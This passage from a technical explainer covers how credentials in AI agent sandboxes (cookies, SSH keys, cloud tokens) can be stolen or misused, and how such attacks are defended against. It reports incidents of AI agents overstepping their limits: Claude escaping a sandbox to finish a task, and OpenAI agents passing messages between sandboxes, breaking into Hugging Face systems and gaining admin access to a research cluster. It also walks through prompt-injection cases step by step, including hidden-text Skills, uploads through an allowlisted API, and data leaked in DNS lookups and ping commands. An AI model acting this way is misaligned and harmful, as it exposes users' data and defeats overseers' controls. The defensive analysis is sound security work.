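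In a second version, Comet changed the password of the 1Password account itself. The extension filled in the old password when the site asked for it. Comet also collected the Secret Key, a long code that 1Password requires along with the password to sign in on a new device. With the new password and the Secret Key, an attacker could open the whole vault on another device. A second factor on the 1Password account would have prevented that login, but would not have stopped Comet from reading out individual entries.

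Perplexity acknowledged a vulnerability and worked on a fix. 1Password concluded, after Zenity reported the problem in November 2025, that its own product had no vulnerability. Hall and Sen (2026), in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, write that the agent bypassed none of the company's controls and did only what a signed-in user could do. They also note that the extension gives access to one item at a time and cannot export everything. This is accurate for the extension, but it is less reassuring given the account takeover, because an attacker who controls the account doesn't need to export anything through the extension.

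1Password added a setting that stops its extension from signing in to the 1Password website automatically, and pointed users to another that asks for confirmation before filling in a login. Perplexity improved its detection of injected instructions, made Comet ask for confirmation more often and let users block the agent on chosen sites. Zenity considers blocking sites the strongest of these protections because it works even if the model follows injected instructions. When Zenity published its findings, users had to turn on the main protections themselves, and the 1Password extension it tested stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default.

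1Password's confirmation prompt appears in a window that Comet cannot see, because Comet works only with web pages. But a computer-use agent sees the whole desktop, so a hijacked one could presumably approve such a prompt if it opened inside the sandbox and needed only a click.

### Approving one login at a time

1Password has since built a way to let agents log in without giving them access to the vault. *Securing AI-driven browser workflows with Browserbase and 1Password* (1P_Blake, 2025) announced the first version in October 2025, for Browserbase's hosted browsers. A year later, 1Password launched a broader version, 1Password for Agents, whose partners include Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Perplexity (1Password, 2026). *1Password's new solution mitigates the security risks of AI agent account access* (McNeal, 2026) names Meta's Muse and the Grok bot as the first agents users could connect.

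1Password has described the design for Claude in most detail. It works roughly like this:

1. Claude reaches a login page and asks 1Password for access, with a short reason if it likes.
2. The 1Password app shows the user which login Claude wants. The user can approve it, choose another or refuse.
3. If the user approves, Claude stops reading the page. The 1Password extension checks the site's address, fills in the login and submits the form.
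4. Claude looks at the page again once the password has gone. If the login failed, the extension clears the form first.

Claude receives the name of the login, the username and the website, but not the password. The extension keeps the approved logins encrypted in memory and deletes them when the task ends, when the browser closes or after nine hours at most. While Claude controls a tab, the extension removes its usual buttons and suggestions from the page so that Claude can't use them to reach a login the user hasn't approved. 1Password treats the reason Claude gives as an untrusted claim, which seems wise because a hijacked agent could give a convincing false reason.

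This would have blocked the Zenity attack when Comet tried to access the unlocked vault, but it would not have prevented every harm. Of the risks that 1Password says it accepts, two matter most for agent sandboxes. Code running under the same user account, or as administrator, can interfere with the protections. And once the login succeeds, 1Password cannot control what the agent does in the account.

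The Claude version requires a Mac and runs on the user's own computer. With a hosted browser, the vault can stay on the user's device, where the user also gives approval, and only the chosen login goes to the remote machine. Attacker code on that machine might still capture the password as the extension fills it in, but it would not get the rest of the vault. This limit on what an attacker can steal is probably the main advantage for a sandbox.

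1Password does not yet support passkeys for Claude, and sites that use a "sign in with Google" button may not work. The user also has to be available, so an agent that needs a fresh login at night will wait until morning.

Any service that supplies logins to many agents is an attractive target. In November 2026 an intruder got into a 1Password employee's GitHub account, used it to push malicious code to some of the company's internal services, and copied customers' names and email addresses. 1Password (2026) says the vaults were unaffected because the company does not hold the passwords and keys that open them. The encryption appears to have limited the damage, but customers still had to look out for convincing fake emails about their accounts.

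### Tying a session to one computer

A password manager can keep the password out of the sandbox, but the session cookie has to be in the browser. To counter cookie theft, Google worked with Microsoft to design Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), a web standard that ties a session to a private key that cannot leave the computer.

When a user logs in to a site that supports it, the browser has the computer's security chip create a pair of keys. The site links the public key to the session and issues a short-lived cookie. To get a new cookie, the browser must prove that it can use the private key, which the chip never reveals. A thief can still copy the cookie, but it soon expires, and the thief's computer cannot get another. Each session has its own key pair, so websites cannot use the keys to track someone across sites.

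Google released DBSC to the public in April 2026 with Chrome 146 on Windows and said that macOS support would follow. On May 28, Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced that DBSC was on by default for customers of Workspace, the company's office software, when they use Chrome on Windows. Ackerman and colleagues report a significant reduction in theft of protected sessions but give no figure.

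This protection does not yet cover agents in Linux sandboxes. According to Chromium's launch notice, *Intent to Ship*, the first version supports security chips only on Windows, and other systems will be supported eventually. Google is also considering keys held in software for devices that have no suitable chip. These would be easier to provide in a sandbox, but also easier for attacker code to steal. Each website must also add the steps that register a key and renew the cookie. Google has done this for its own accounts, but a small supplier's portal may never do so.

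DBSC also conflicts with a common way of running agents. Hosted services often save a browser profile when a task ends and load it on another machine for the next task. This works because copied cookies stay valid, which DBSC is meant to prevent. A bound session would fail on the new machine at its first renewal, and the user would have to log in again. Developers could keep each agent on one long-lived virtual machine with a simulated security chip, but they would lose some of the benefit of a disposable sandbox.

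Even when DBSC works perfectly, it only stops a thief from using the session on another computer. The website keeps renewing the cookie because the agent's browser keeps proving that it has the key, so attacker code in the sandbox can send requests through that browser and the site will accept them. DBSC also doesn't protect saved passwords. Someone who steals one can log in from another computer, unless a second factor prevents it, and get a new session bound to that computer.

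### The invoice agent's mailbox

If the invoice agent's virtual machine has no keyring, the fake viewer can read both cookies and both saved passwords, because it runs under the account that owns the browser profile. A keyring would probably not stop it for long. If the harness controls the browser through an open port, the viewer can use that port instead.

The webmail session is likely to be the most valuable of the four. Whoever has it can read the company's correspondence and write to customers from its real address, for example to tell them to send payments to a new bank account. Many services send password-reset links by email, so whoever has the session may also get into accounts that the agent never used. A session on the supplier's portal would allow less, perhaps some false orders or a changed delivery address.

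The company saved the two passwords so that the agent could log in again when a session expired. If the webmail also asks for a code from an employee's phone, the agent can't log in with the saved password because it can't get the code. The company could install a program in the virtual machine to generate the codes, which would let the agent work without interruption, but the viewer would then find both the password and the code generator there.

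Deleting the saved passwords would be safer. When a session expired, an employee would take over the screen to log in, or approve a single login through a password manager. On some mornings the invoices would wait until someone arrived, but a thief would get only the two sessions and couldn't start new ones.

After an attack, the company would have to sign out every session at both websites, and change both passwords if they were saved in the browser. It should also check the mailbox's settings, because an intruder with a few minutes in a webmail account can add a rule that forwards copies of incoming mail to an outside address. On many services, that rule keeps working after the sessions end and the password changes.

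## SSH keys and cloud tokens

The invoice agent's other two secrets are stored in ordinary files. The agent uses an SSH key in its home folder to copy finished records to the accounting server, and a cloud access key in a configuration file to archive the invoices. Unattended agents rely on such keys because a program can use them without a browser, a phone code or human help.

### How an SSH key logs a user in

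SSH is the usual way to open a command line on another computer over a network, and programs also use it to copy files. People can log in with a password, but unattended programs mostly use a key pair, which is two matching values generated together. The user keeps the private key and puts the public key on the server, in a file that lists the keys accepted for an account. The public key does not have to be secret, because nobody can feasibly work out the private key from it.

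Ylonen and Lonvick (2006), in *The Secure Shell (SSH) Authentication Protocol*, set out the login, which goes roughly like this:

1. The user's computer and the server open an encrypted connection, which has its own identifier.
2. The user's computer writes a message with that identifier, the account name and the public key, and signs it with the private key.
3. The server checks that the account's list includes the public key and that the signature matches it. If so, it accepts the login, unless it also requires something else, such as a password.

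An SSH key is safer in transit than an API key, which a program sends to the service with every request. The private SSH key never crosses the network, and a signature made for one connection does not work on another. But the server checks only the signature, and a copy of the private key produces equally valid signatures, so a private key in a file is a bearer credential. NIST's *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)*, a 2015 guide from the US standards agency, warns that anyone who gets a copy, whether from the machine, a backup or malware, can try to log in with it.

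Attacker code can look for SSH private keys in a known place. According to OpenBSD's *ssh*, the manual for the most common SSH program, the keys are by default in a folder called .ssh in the user's home folder, under names such as id_ed25519 and id_rsa. The program ignores a private key that other accounts can access, so the file's permissions are usually strict. Code that runs under the agent's own account can still read the key, because that account needs read access to use it.

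### What a passphrase protects

A user can encrypt the private key with a passphrase, so someone who finds the file on a lost laptop or an old backup can't use it without guessing the passphrase. But someone has to type the passphrase before the key will work, and nobody is there to type it when the invoice agent copies its records each morning.

NIST notes that keys for automated access usually have no passphrase for this reason. Writing the passphrase into a script adds little security, since code that can read the key can probably read the script too. NIST expects only a limited gain from having the script fetch the passphrase from a vault, since attacker code under the same account can generally fetch it too.

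A passphrase can protect an SSH key in a stored copy of the sandbox. If the sandbox gets the passphrase from an outside server each time it starts, a leaked copy of the disk contains only the encrypted key. Once the agent has unlocked the key, though, the passphrase does not protect it from other code running in the sandbox.

### Letting code sign without giving it the key

A signing agent, which SSH manuals call an agent, is a program that holds private keys and signs messages on request. The user types the passphrase once, and the signing agent keeps the key in memory. *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol*, a standard by Miller published in May 2026, describes how other programs connect to the signing agent through a socket (a local connection point) to list the available keys and request signatures. The protocol has no request that returns a private key.

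SSH can also forward this connection to another machine, so that programs there can use the keys without having them. Docker does something similar for its agent sandboxes. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the private keys stay on the host, and programs in the sandbox can request signatures but can't read or copy a key. Docker turns forwarding on by default for sandboxes on the user's own computer, but the newest type of agent configuration also has to request it.

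If the fake viewer finds a key file, the viewer's maker can log in from anywhere until someone removes the public key from the server. With a forwarded signing agent, the viewer can get signatures only while it is connected to the socket, so it loses access to the key when the sandbox stops. Until then, it may be able to relay messages that let another machine log in, if the sandbox's network rules allow it to contact that machine.

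One login may be enough for lasting access, because the attacker can add their own public key to the account's list of authorized keys on the server and then log in without the signing agent. NIST calls these backdoor keys and warns that they can go unnoticed for years because organizations often don't check the lists.

Forwarding can also expose more keys than copying does. Copying one key file into the sandbox puts that key at risk, but forwarding a developer's everyday signing agent may let code in the sandbox use every key loaded in the agent, including keys for servers unrelated to the task. Miller advises users not to forward a signing agent to machines they do not fully trust. It is hard to fully trust a sandbox that runs programs an AI model has downloaded, so Docker's default seems permissive.

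A developer can reduce this risk by running a separate signing agent that holds only the key for the task. The protocol also lets the signing agent delete a key after a set time or ask the user to confirm every signature. Confirmation would reveal an unexpected login, but it would also hold up the invoice agent each morning until someone approved the login. A time limit suits that agent better, since it needs the key only for a few minutes a day.

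### Cloud keys and repository tokens

Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, notes that coding agents tend to inherit whatever credentials are in the developer's environment, such as an SSH key, a GitHub token and a cloud login. Many of these last a long time. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. In that analysis, 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth.

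On Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud platform, the long-lived credential is an access key, which consists of an identifier and a secret that programs use to sign their requests. AWS's *Manage access keys for IAM users* notes that the shared credentials file, where the AWS command-line tool looks for access keys, stores them in plain text. It also warns that sharing a key might give someone "permanent access" to the account, since the key has no expiry date.

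AWS recommends temporary credentials instead. These work in almost the same way but include a third part, a session token, and expire after anywhere from a few minutes to several hours, according to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*. A program usually gets them by taking on a role (a set of permissions it can borrow) or, on a cloud server, by requesting them from the metadata service at a local address. They help less if the sandbox also holds a long-lived access key for requesting new ones, because a thief would take that key instead.

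Google Cloud service accounts belong to programs instead of people. A developer can download a service account's private key as a file, typically in JSON, and copy it to any machine. Google Cloud says these keys do not expire by default, though customers can set a limit for new ones. It also says service accounts often have more privileged access than the accounts people use, so a stolen key file can give a thief more access than an employee's password would.

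GitHub, where many companies keep their code, lists nine types of credential that programs can use, one of which lasts only as long as a single automated job. The broadest of the common types is the classic personal access token, which can cover every repository its owner can access. A deploy key is an SSH key for a single repository.

| Credential | Where it usually sits in a sandbox | How long it works | What it typically opens |
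|---|---|---|---|
| SSH private key | The .ssh folder | Until someone removes the public key from the server | An account on one or more servers |
| AWS access key | Credentials file or environment variable | Until someone disables or deletes it | Anything from one storage area to most of a company's cloud account |
| Temporary AWS credentials | Environment variable or a tool's saved files | Minutes to hours, with one hour as the default for a role | Whatever the role permits |
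| Google service-account key | JSON file | No expiry by default | Whatever the service account may use |
| GitHub classic personal token | Environment variable or a tool's saved login | Until someone revokes it or it goes unused for a year | Private code in the owner's repositories |
| GitHub app installation token | Environment variable or Git settings | One hour | Repositories where the app has access |
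| GitHub deploy key | The .ssh folder | Until someone deletes it | One repository |

Any program running under the agent's account can normally read all of these, and so can anything with administrator rights.

GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* says the company automatically revokes a personal token if someone pushes it to a public repository or nobody uses it for a year. Neither rule is likely to help after a thief takes a token from a sandbox, because the thief has no reason to publish it and using it would keep it from counting as unused.

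Revoking a stolen token may still leave the thief with a working SSH key. GitHub warns that SSH keys created with a member's fine-grained token, the newer type that can be limited to chosen repositories, keep working after an organization's owner revokes the token.

### How secrets get into the sandbox

People usually put secrets in a sandbox because a task needs them. Cua, a company that makes sandboxes for computer-use agents, has changed its instructions for doing this. In April 2026, Cua's *Secrets & Environment Variables* told developers not to store API keys, passwords or tokens in an image's environment settings, because anyone who could inspect the image's specification would see them. The same page showed how to copy an SSH key into a sandbox, using sample code that read the user's own private key from their computer and wrote it to the .ssh folder of the sandbox's root account.

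The two pieces of advice did not strictly contradict each other, because many people may download an image, whereas the sample code put the key in a single temporary sandbox. But the key was the user's own, and such a key may give access to several servers and stay in use for years. The code restricted the key file to its owner, but the owner was root, and the example ran its commands as root. If the agent ran commands through the same interface, any of them could read the key.

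In the September 2026 version of *Pass secrets into a sandbox*, Cua tells developers to create a key for the task instead of copying their own, as it previously advised. The sample code writes this key to a private temporary folder, runs the program that needs it, and deletes the file when the program exits. Cua warns that file permissions do not stop root or other programs under the same account from reading the key, and that a timeout or lost connection can prevent the deletion. It tells developers to revoke the key when the task is finished.

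This advice is much better because a stolen key gives access to less and should soon stop working. But the key is still in the sandbox while the program runs, and attacker code can copy it in a moment. The sample also puts the whole private key in the text of the command that creates the file. Cua warns that commands containing secrets can show up in logs and lists of running processes. On Linux, every account can normally see the commands that other accounts are running, so code under a different account might read the key from the command without opening the protected file.

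Developers sometimes write a key to a file because other methods fail. *PEM keys get cut off for cloud agents*, a thread on the forum of the coding company Cursor, describes a private key that was cut short when a user tried to pass it to an agent's virtual machine. The solution was to encode the key as a single line, store that as a secret, and have the virtual machine decode it into a file called key.pem. This worked, but the steps don't include deleting the file afterwards.

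A secret in a container image is harder to remove. Each step in building the image adds a layer. If one step copies in a key and a later step deletes it, the key no longer appears in the finished container, but anyone with the image can still extract it from the earlier layer.

Snapshots, which are saved copies of a sandbox, can cause a similar problem. According to Cua's *Sandbox SDK*, which calls them checkpoints, a snapshot of a virtual machine includes its memory as well as its disk, so it may contain a key that the agent has unlocked or a program has just deleted. Copies of a checkpoint can be on several machines. Deleting the checkpoint removes those copies, but sandboxes already started from it keep running with any keys they contain. Cua therefore tells developers not to take a snapshot while a sandbox holds credentials. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing service account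 keys* lists backup storage and temporary folders among the places where thieves look for keys.

When a person or an agent types a command in a terminal, the shell also usually saves it, including any password or token in it, to a history file in the home folder. Docker warns users of its tool for storing secrets about this, and recommends entering the secret at a prompt or passing it through standard input to keep it out of the command.

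Logging in to a command-line tool can leave a token behind unnoticed, because the tool saves one so that later commands work without another login. In GitHub's tool, the command `gh auth token` prints the saved token. Docker suggests running it on the host so that the real token never enters the sandbox. If the developer has logged in inside the sandbox instead, an attacker's code can run the same command there, and the attacker doesn't need to know where the token is stored.

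### What the invoice agent's keys open

The company created the SSH key for copying files, but unless the key is restricted, it also gives command-line access to the accounting server. According to NIST, an intruder who gets into an account this way can generally read and change all the account's data and the memory of its running programs. The fake viewer's maker could copy the company's financial records or change a supplier's bank details before the next payment.

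The accounting server may hold its own keys, such as one for sending backups to another machine. NIST calls using such keys to move from server to server "pivoting", and warns that an attack can often spread to most of an organization's servers after the first few. Its guide recommends restricting each automated key on the server to particular commands and network addresses. An address restriction would keep the viewer's maker from using a copied key on another computer, but the viewer could still log in from the virtual machine.

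The damage a thief can do with the cloud key depends on the permissions the company gave it. If the key can only add files to the invoice archive, a thief could fill the archive with junk but not read it. If someone gave the key broad permissions to save time, the thief could download years of invoices or start expensive servers at the company's cost. If the key can manage users, the thief could also create another access key. AWS tells customers with a leaked key to look for unfamiliar servers, changed access rules for stored files, altered firewall settings and sudden increases in the bill.

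As with the model key, deleting the virtual machine would not revoke either of these keys. The accounting server would still list the public key, and AWS would still list the access key as active, because neither service keeps track of the virtual machine.

The company would have to remove the public key from the server and disable the access key at AWS. Removing the public key does not disconnect someone who is already logged in, so the company should also close any open SSH sessions. Temporary credentials that the thief obtained with the access key may also keep working until they expire. The company should then look for public keys and cloud access keys that the thief has added. That may be difficult. NIST found in 2015 that many organizations did not know how many SSH keys gave access to their systems or who had copies.

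## Why isolating the machine does not protect the secrets inside it

The fake viewer can reach every one of the invoice agent's secrets without touching the company's host computer. The same is true of most computer-use agents, because four premises usually hold for them:

1. Attacker code that runs in the sandbox has the agent's authority.
2. Whatever the agent can use, that code can read or use.
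3. Most of the agent's secrets are bearer credentials, so a copy works from any machine.
4. The sandbox has some way to send data out.

An attacker can copy the agent's credentials and use them elsewhere until they expire or someone revokes them. This doesn't require access to the host, so even perfect isolation between the sandbox and the host leaves the agent's accounts exposed.

An attacker can do harm without all four. Code that has the agent's authority and can use its logins can misuse them for as long as it runs. If the code can also copy a credential and send it out, the attacker can keep the access after the code stops.

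Web developers have long had a similar problem, because nothing isolates a malicious script in a web page from the page's own code. *OAuth 2.0 for Browser-Based Applications* (Parecki, De Ryck and Waite), a best-practice guide to handling logins in web pages, tells developers to assume that a malicious script has the same privileges as the page's own code.

### When the model resists planted instructions

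The attack on the invoice agent begins when the model follows instructions in a document, which newer models seldom do. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. A developer might conclude that attacker code will hardly ever run, so what it is allowed to do no longer matters much.

Attacker code can get into the sandbox without fooling the model. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes an attack on a Microsoft 365 agent that works with the user's own permissions. The attack relied on a Skill, a package of instructions and scripts that gives an agent a new ability. In the demonstration, the user had found a Skill online that compared two documents for inconsistencies. When the user asked the agent to check a contract against a proposal, one of the Skill's scripts produced a full report and also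 connected to the attacker's server. The user had asked for the Skill by name, so the model had little reason to refuse to run it.

Users can also pass on an attacker's instructions. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested this by emailing an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of it looked like routine setup, but one step told Claude to read the employee's AWS credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defenses look for actions the user did not ask for, but here the request came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would have stopped the attack.

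*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. It argues against relying on the model alone, even though better models stop many attacks. Instructions in ordinary language are often unclear about what the user has authorized, and the same model can behave differently from one run to the next. Anthropic has also seen Claude escape a sandbox to finish a task, with no attacker involved.

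A resistant model runs attacker code less often, which is a large benefit, but any attacker code that does run still has the same authority.

### When the code cannot read the secret

Developers can try to keep a secret where attacker code cannot read it, for example under a separate user account. Cowork creates a new account with few privileges for each command. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reports that someone who can already run code on the host can bypass this protection, but Anthropic does not consider the bypass a security issue. Some agents have weaker barriers. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they tested enforce file restrictions at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming content. An attacker who takes over that code may therefore be able to bypass the restrictions.

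A security chip is a stronger barrier, because no program can read the private keys it holds. But W3C's draft standard *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025) acknowledges that any program running as the user can probably still get signatures from the chip.

This limit applies to both accounts and chips. The agent must be able to use its logins, and a website usually cannot distinguish the agent's requests from those of a program the agent has started. Parecki and colleagues similarly note that if a separate component adds the access token to a web page's requests, it will also add the token to requests from a malicious script on that page.

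A developer can therefore hide a secret completely only if the agent's browser and commands never need it, which rules out the webmail session.

### Use in place

Use in place means misusing a credential from inside the sandbox without copying it out. The attacker's code sends a request through the agent's browser, signing agent or other connection, and the service accepts it because the credential is genuine. This differs both from stealing the credential and from escaping to the host:

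| | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs | What ends the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in place | Sends requests from the sandbox with the agent's credential | Code running in the sandbox while the agent's access works | Stopping the code or withdrawing the agent's access |
| Theft | Copies the credential and uses it on another machine | A credential that works elsewhere and a way to send it out | Expiry or revocation |
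| Escape to the host | Gets past the sandbox and reaches the computer that runs it | A flaw in the sandbox or its settings | Repairing the flaw and cleaning the host |

*It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a sandbox escape in which Cowork could reach files on the user's Mac. Fixing such a flaw protects the host but leaves the credentials inside the sandbox as exposed as before.

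An attacker who can only use a secret where it is stored gains less than one who steals it. Parecki and colleagues explain that someone who hijacks a program in a browser does not control its tokens and has to work within the restrictions on that program. They also say that the only way to prevent this kind of hijacking is to keep the malicious code from running.

In *Security boundaries in agentic architectures*, Ubl and Arora (2026), of the hosting company Vercel, describe a proxy outside the agent's sandbox that adds credentials to outgoing requests, so code inside never sees them. This prevents copying, but the code can still make requests that the user never wanted, and the proxy will add the credentials to those too.

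In the attack on Copilot Cowork, for example, a malicious script connected to the attacker's server, fetched commands, ran them in the sandbox and returned the results. The attacker used the agent's connection to Outlook to list the user's messages and read a thread about a business deal. Pressing the stop button did not end the attack, because programs already running in the background kept running. PromptArmor reported the problem on June 24, 2026, and Microsoft had mitigated it by August 19.

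An attacker can also misuse a service that the developer considers harmless. In an earlier attack on Copilot Cowork, PromptArmor found that the agent needed approval for many sensitive actions but not for sending its own user an email or Teams message. Planted instructions made the agent send messages containing images from an outside website. When the user opened a message, the request for the image could carry data to the attacker. Willison (2026) explains that this data could include OneDrive download links that work without a login, which the attacker could use to fetch the files.

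The agent in this attack used only permitted services, and the leak occurred when the user opened the message. A developer who had blocked every attempt to copy a credential out of the sandbox would still have needed to consider what the agent could do with its ordinary permissions.

### When the credential cannot be copied

This argument assumes that the secrets are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds them. That would be false if every secret in a sandbox were tied to one device, as DBSC ties a browser session, and attackers could then use the secrets only on that device. The secrets in today's sandboxes are mostly ordinary keys, tokens and cookies, so this objection applies more to future sandboxes.

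Even if a credential cannot be copied out of the sandbox, an attacker may be able to use it to get another one that can. Parecki and colleagues describe how a malicious script in a web page can do this. The script opens a hidden frame and starts a new login, which the login service approves because the user already has a session. It then sends the resulting code to the attacker, who exchanges it for new tokens. Binding tokens to a key does not prevent this, because the attacker can bind the new tokens to their own key.

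Device-bound sessions can have a similar gap when used with single sign-on, because the central login service often doesn't ask a logged-in user for a password. Malware with brief access to the device could use this to start a session on another site, tied to a key that the malware had made and could copy. The W3C draft closes the gap by letting the login service and the other site share the original key, but both have to support this.

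OneDrive's download links have much the same effect, as does adding an attacker's own SSH key to the accounting server. In each case, using a credential for a few minutes, without copying it, can produce access that lasts longer. Whether a credential can be copied therefore matters less if its account can issue new ones without a person's approval.

A sandbox can make it harder to notice an attacker using a secret inside it. W3C also expects device-bound sessions to force malware to act on the victim's own device, where security software can more easily detect it, but this benefit may not extend to an agent's sandbox. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why their monitoring software could not observe activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic answered that the isolation that contained Claude also kept the software out. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards,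 but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Files that left Claude Cowork through an approved address

An outbound allowlist is the most direct way to keep data from leaving the sandbox. The usual kind checks only where each web request is going, which is enough to stop the simplest thefts. With an allowlist in place, the fake viewer could not send the model key to its maker's server, and Claude could not have posted the employee's AWS credentials to the researcher's address. But the agent has to reach some services to do its work, and an attacker may be able to use those to get data out.

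Johann Rehberger, who had tricked Claude into running his program in 2024, found such a route in October 2025. Claude's chat service could run code in a sandbox that, by default, could contact only a short list of addresses, mainly to download software packages. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* reports that the first address on the list was Anthropic's own API. Programs use this address to call Claude, but they can also upload files to it, and each file goes to the account whose API key was sent with it.

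Rehberger put instructions in a document for Claude to analyze. The instructions were to save the user's latest conversation to a file and upload it with an API key Rehberger had supplied, so the file went to his account instead of the user's. He could take up to 30 MB at a time.

The attack worked on the first try, but then Claude began to refuse, partly because an API key in the text looked suspicious. Encoding the instructions did not reliably help the attack, but it helped to add plenty of harmless code, such as a line that prints a greeting.

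Rehberger reported this on October 25. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it concerned the model's safety. On October 30 the company confirmed that such problems were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. Rehberger suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

Anthropic had not yet fixed the problem when it released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor published a demonstration, which Willison (2026) summarized on January 14. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* sets out the attack in these steps:

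1. The user gives Cowork access to a folder of confidential real estate documents.
2. The user uploads a Word file found online that looks like a Skill. It contains instructions in white 1-point type on a white background, with the lines squeezed together so that a person is very unlikely to notice them.
3. The user asks Cowork to analyze the documents with the Skill.
4. The hidden instructions tell Claude to upload the largest file it can find to Anthropic's API, using the attacker's key. Claude runs the command without asking the user for approval.
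5. The attacker finds the file in their own Anthropic account and can ask Claude questions about it.

The stolen file was a loan estimate containing financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers. The researchers used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, they got the more resistant Opus 4.5 to upload customer records using a malicious guide to integrating an AI tool.

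The proxy that enforced Cowork's allowlist let the request through because it went to an approved address. It did not check whose account would receive the data. The attacker did not break out of the virtual machine or steal a credential. Anthropic later wrote that the sandbox had "worked perfectly" and the files had still gotten out. A password or private key saved in the same folder could have been taken the same way.

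### What an allowlist entry permits

Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a set of destinations safe for Claude to contact. After the disclosure, it described each entry as a "capability grant", because approving an address lets an attacker use every function available there. Anthropic had approved the API so that Cowork could call its model, but this also allowed uploads to any Anthropic customer's account.

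The company fixed this by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which inspects requests to the API. It passes only those that carry the session token Anthropic issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects a key supplied by an attacker. It also blocks certain headers that could get Anthropic's servers to fetch data from elsewhere. Rehberger had proposed a similar fix.

Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those sent by other programs. But attacker code with administrator rights in the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy. The check also applies only to Anthropic's API, so every other approved service needs its own check.

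The invoice agent needs at least five entries on its allowlist:

- **Webmail.** The agent only reads the mail, but the same website lets the fake viewer send a message, with attachments, to anyone.
- **The supplier's portal.** The viewer could place an order or put data in a message to the supplier. This would help the viewer's maker only if they could read it there.
- **The accounting server.** The viewer could copy data to the server, but its maker would still need a way to collect it.
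- **Cloud storage.** Many customers of a cloud provider use addresses in the same domain. If the list approves the whole domain, the viewer can bring its own access key and upload the browser's cookies to its maker's storage.
- **The model provider.** The viewer could use the method that worked on Cowork, unless the provider or the sandbox checks whose account receives a file.

The company could approve only its own storage area, if its proxy can tell one customer's storage from another's. Webmail is harder to restrict because users usually read and send mail on the same website. Rehberger suspected that other entries on Claude's default list, such as those for package managers, would allow similar attacks.

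An allowlist may also not cover some kinds of traffic. Docker's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) records a flaw in Docker Sandboxes, whose allowlist covered only web requests. Code could still send data out by hiding it in name lookups, the queries that turn a website's name into a network address. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar attack on Claude Code, which asked for approval before running many network commands but not before running `ping`, a tool for testing connections. The attacker planted instructions telling Claude to put secrets in the name of the machine to ping, and looking up that name sent the secrets to the attacker.

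An allowlist is still worth having, because it forces an attacker to find a route that works for the particular sandbox. But it does little to stop an attacker from using a secret from within the sandbox, because the services the attacker wants to misuse are already on the list.

### When the developer deletes the sandbox

Another objection is that many sandboxes last for only one task. Ubl and Arora recommend running each program an agent writes in a fresh virtual machine, then destroying the machine. This prevents the next program from finding secrets left by the last one. It also ends any use of the secrets from inside the machine, because the attacker's code is destroyed too.

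A stolen credential, however, still works after the sandbox is gone, as the invoice agent's keys would. Parecki and colleagues distinguish access tokens, which typically work for minutes or hours, from refresh tokens, which programs use to get new access tokens. Refresh tokens often last for hours or days.

Short-lived tokens reduce this risk, but an attacker can take a new copy every few seconds and keep the latest. If the service issues a new refresh token each time a program uses the old one, it can detect theft when two parties try to use the same token. An attacker can avoid detection by waiting until the legitimate program has stopped, as it does when the sandbox is destroyed at the end of a task, and then using the program's last token.

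An attacker's instructions may also outlast the sandbox. Anthropic warns that agents keep more and more data between sessions, including memories, project instructions and shared folders. If an attacker plants instructions in any of these, the agent reads them again in its next sandbox. The developer will usually have given that sandbox the same logins, so the attack can start again.

### Sandboxes with no network, no secrets or only a model key

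A sandbox with no network connection cannot send a credential to a thief. It also cannot use one to log in to an outside service, so there is seldom a good reason to store credentials in it. An offline sandbox suits an agent that edits local files or operates an old desktop program, but not one that has to read webmail.

A sandbox that seems to have no network access may still have an indirect route out. Microsoft intended Copilot Cowork's sandbox to block network access, but PromptArmor's script got around the block. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a more serious case at OpenAI, in which agents were working on internal tests in separate sandboxes with some of the models' safeguards turned off. The sandboxes restricted direct connections but shared a service for downloading software packages, which the agents found they could use to pass messages between sandboxes and make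 requests to the internet. With no outside attacker directing them, the agents went on to break into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Secrets can also leave the sandbox in the agent's results. If the harness runs outside the sandbox, it still collects screenshots and finished files from it. Attacker code could hide a leftover key in a document, and everyone who received the document would also receive the key. A developer who relies on having no network therefore needs to check both the services the sandbox shares with other machines and the files that leave it.

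If the sandbox has no keys, logins or private files, the argument no longer applies. An agent that compares prices on public websites in a logged-out browser comes close to this. Attacker code would have no account to take over, though it could still give the user false results or waste computing time.

A sandbox with no stored secrets can still give an attacker access to accounts and data. If a proxy outside the sandbox adds credentials to its requests, attacker code inside can use those accounts through the proxy. If the sandbox runs on a cloud server, the code may be able to request temporary credentials from the provider's metadata service. Some internal company systems accept requests from any machine on the same network without a login. The attack on Cowork took private documents, which can be worth more than a password. A developer has to consider what the sandbox can reach and what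 files it holds, as well as search it for keys.

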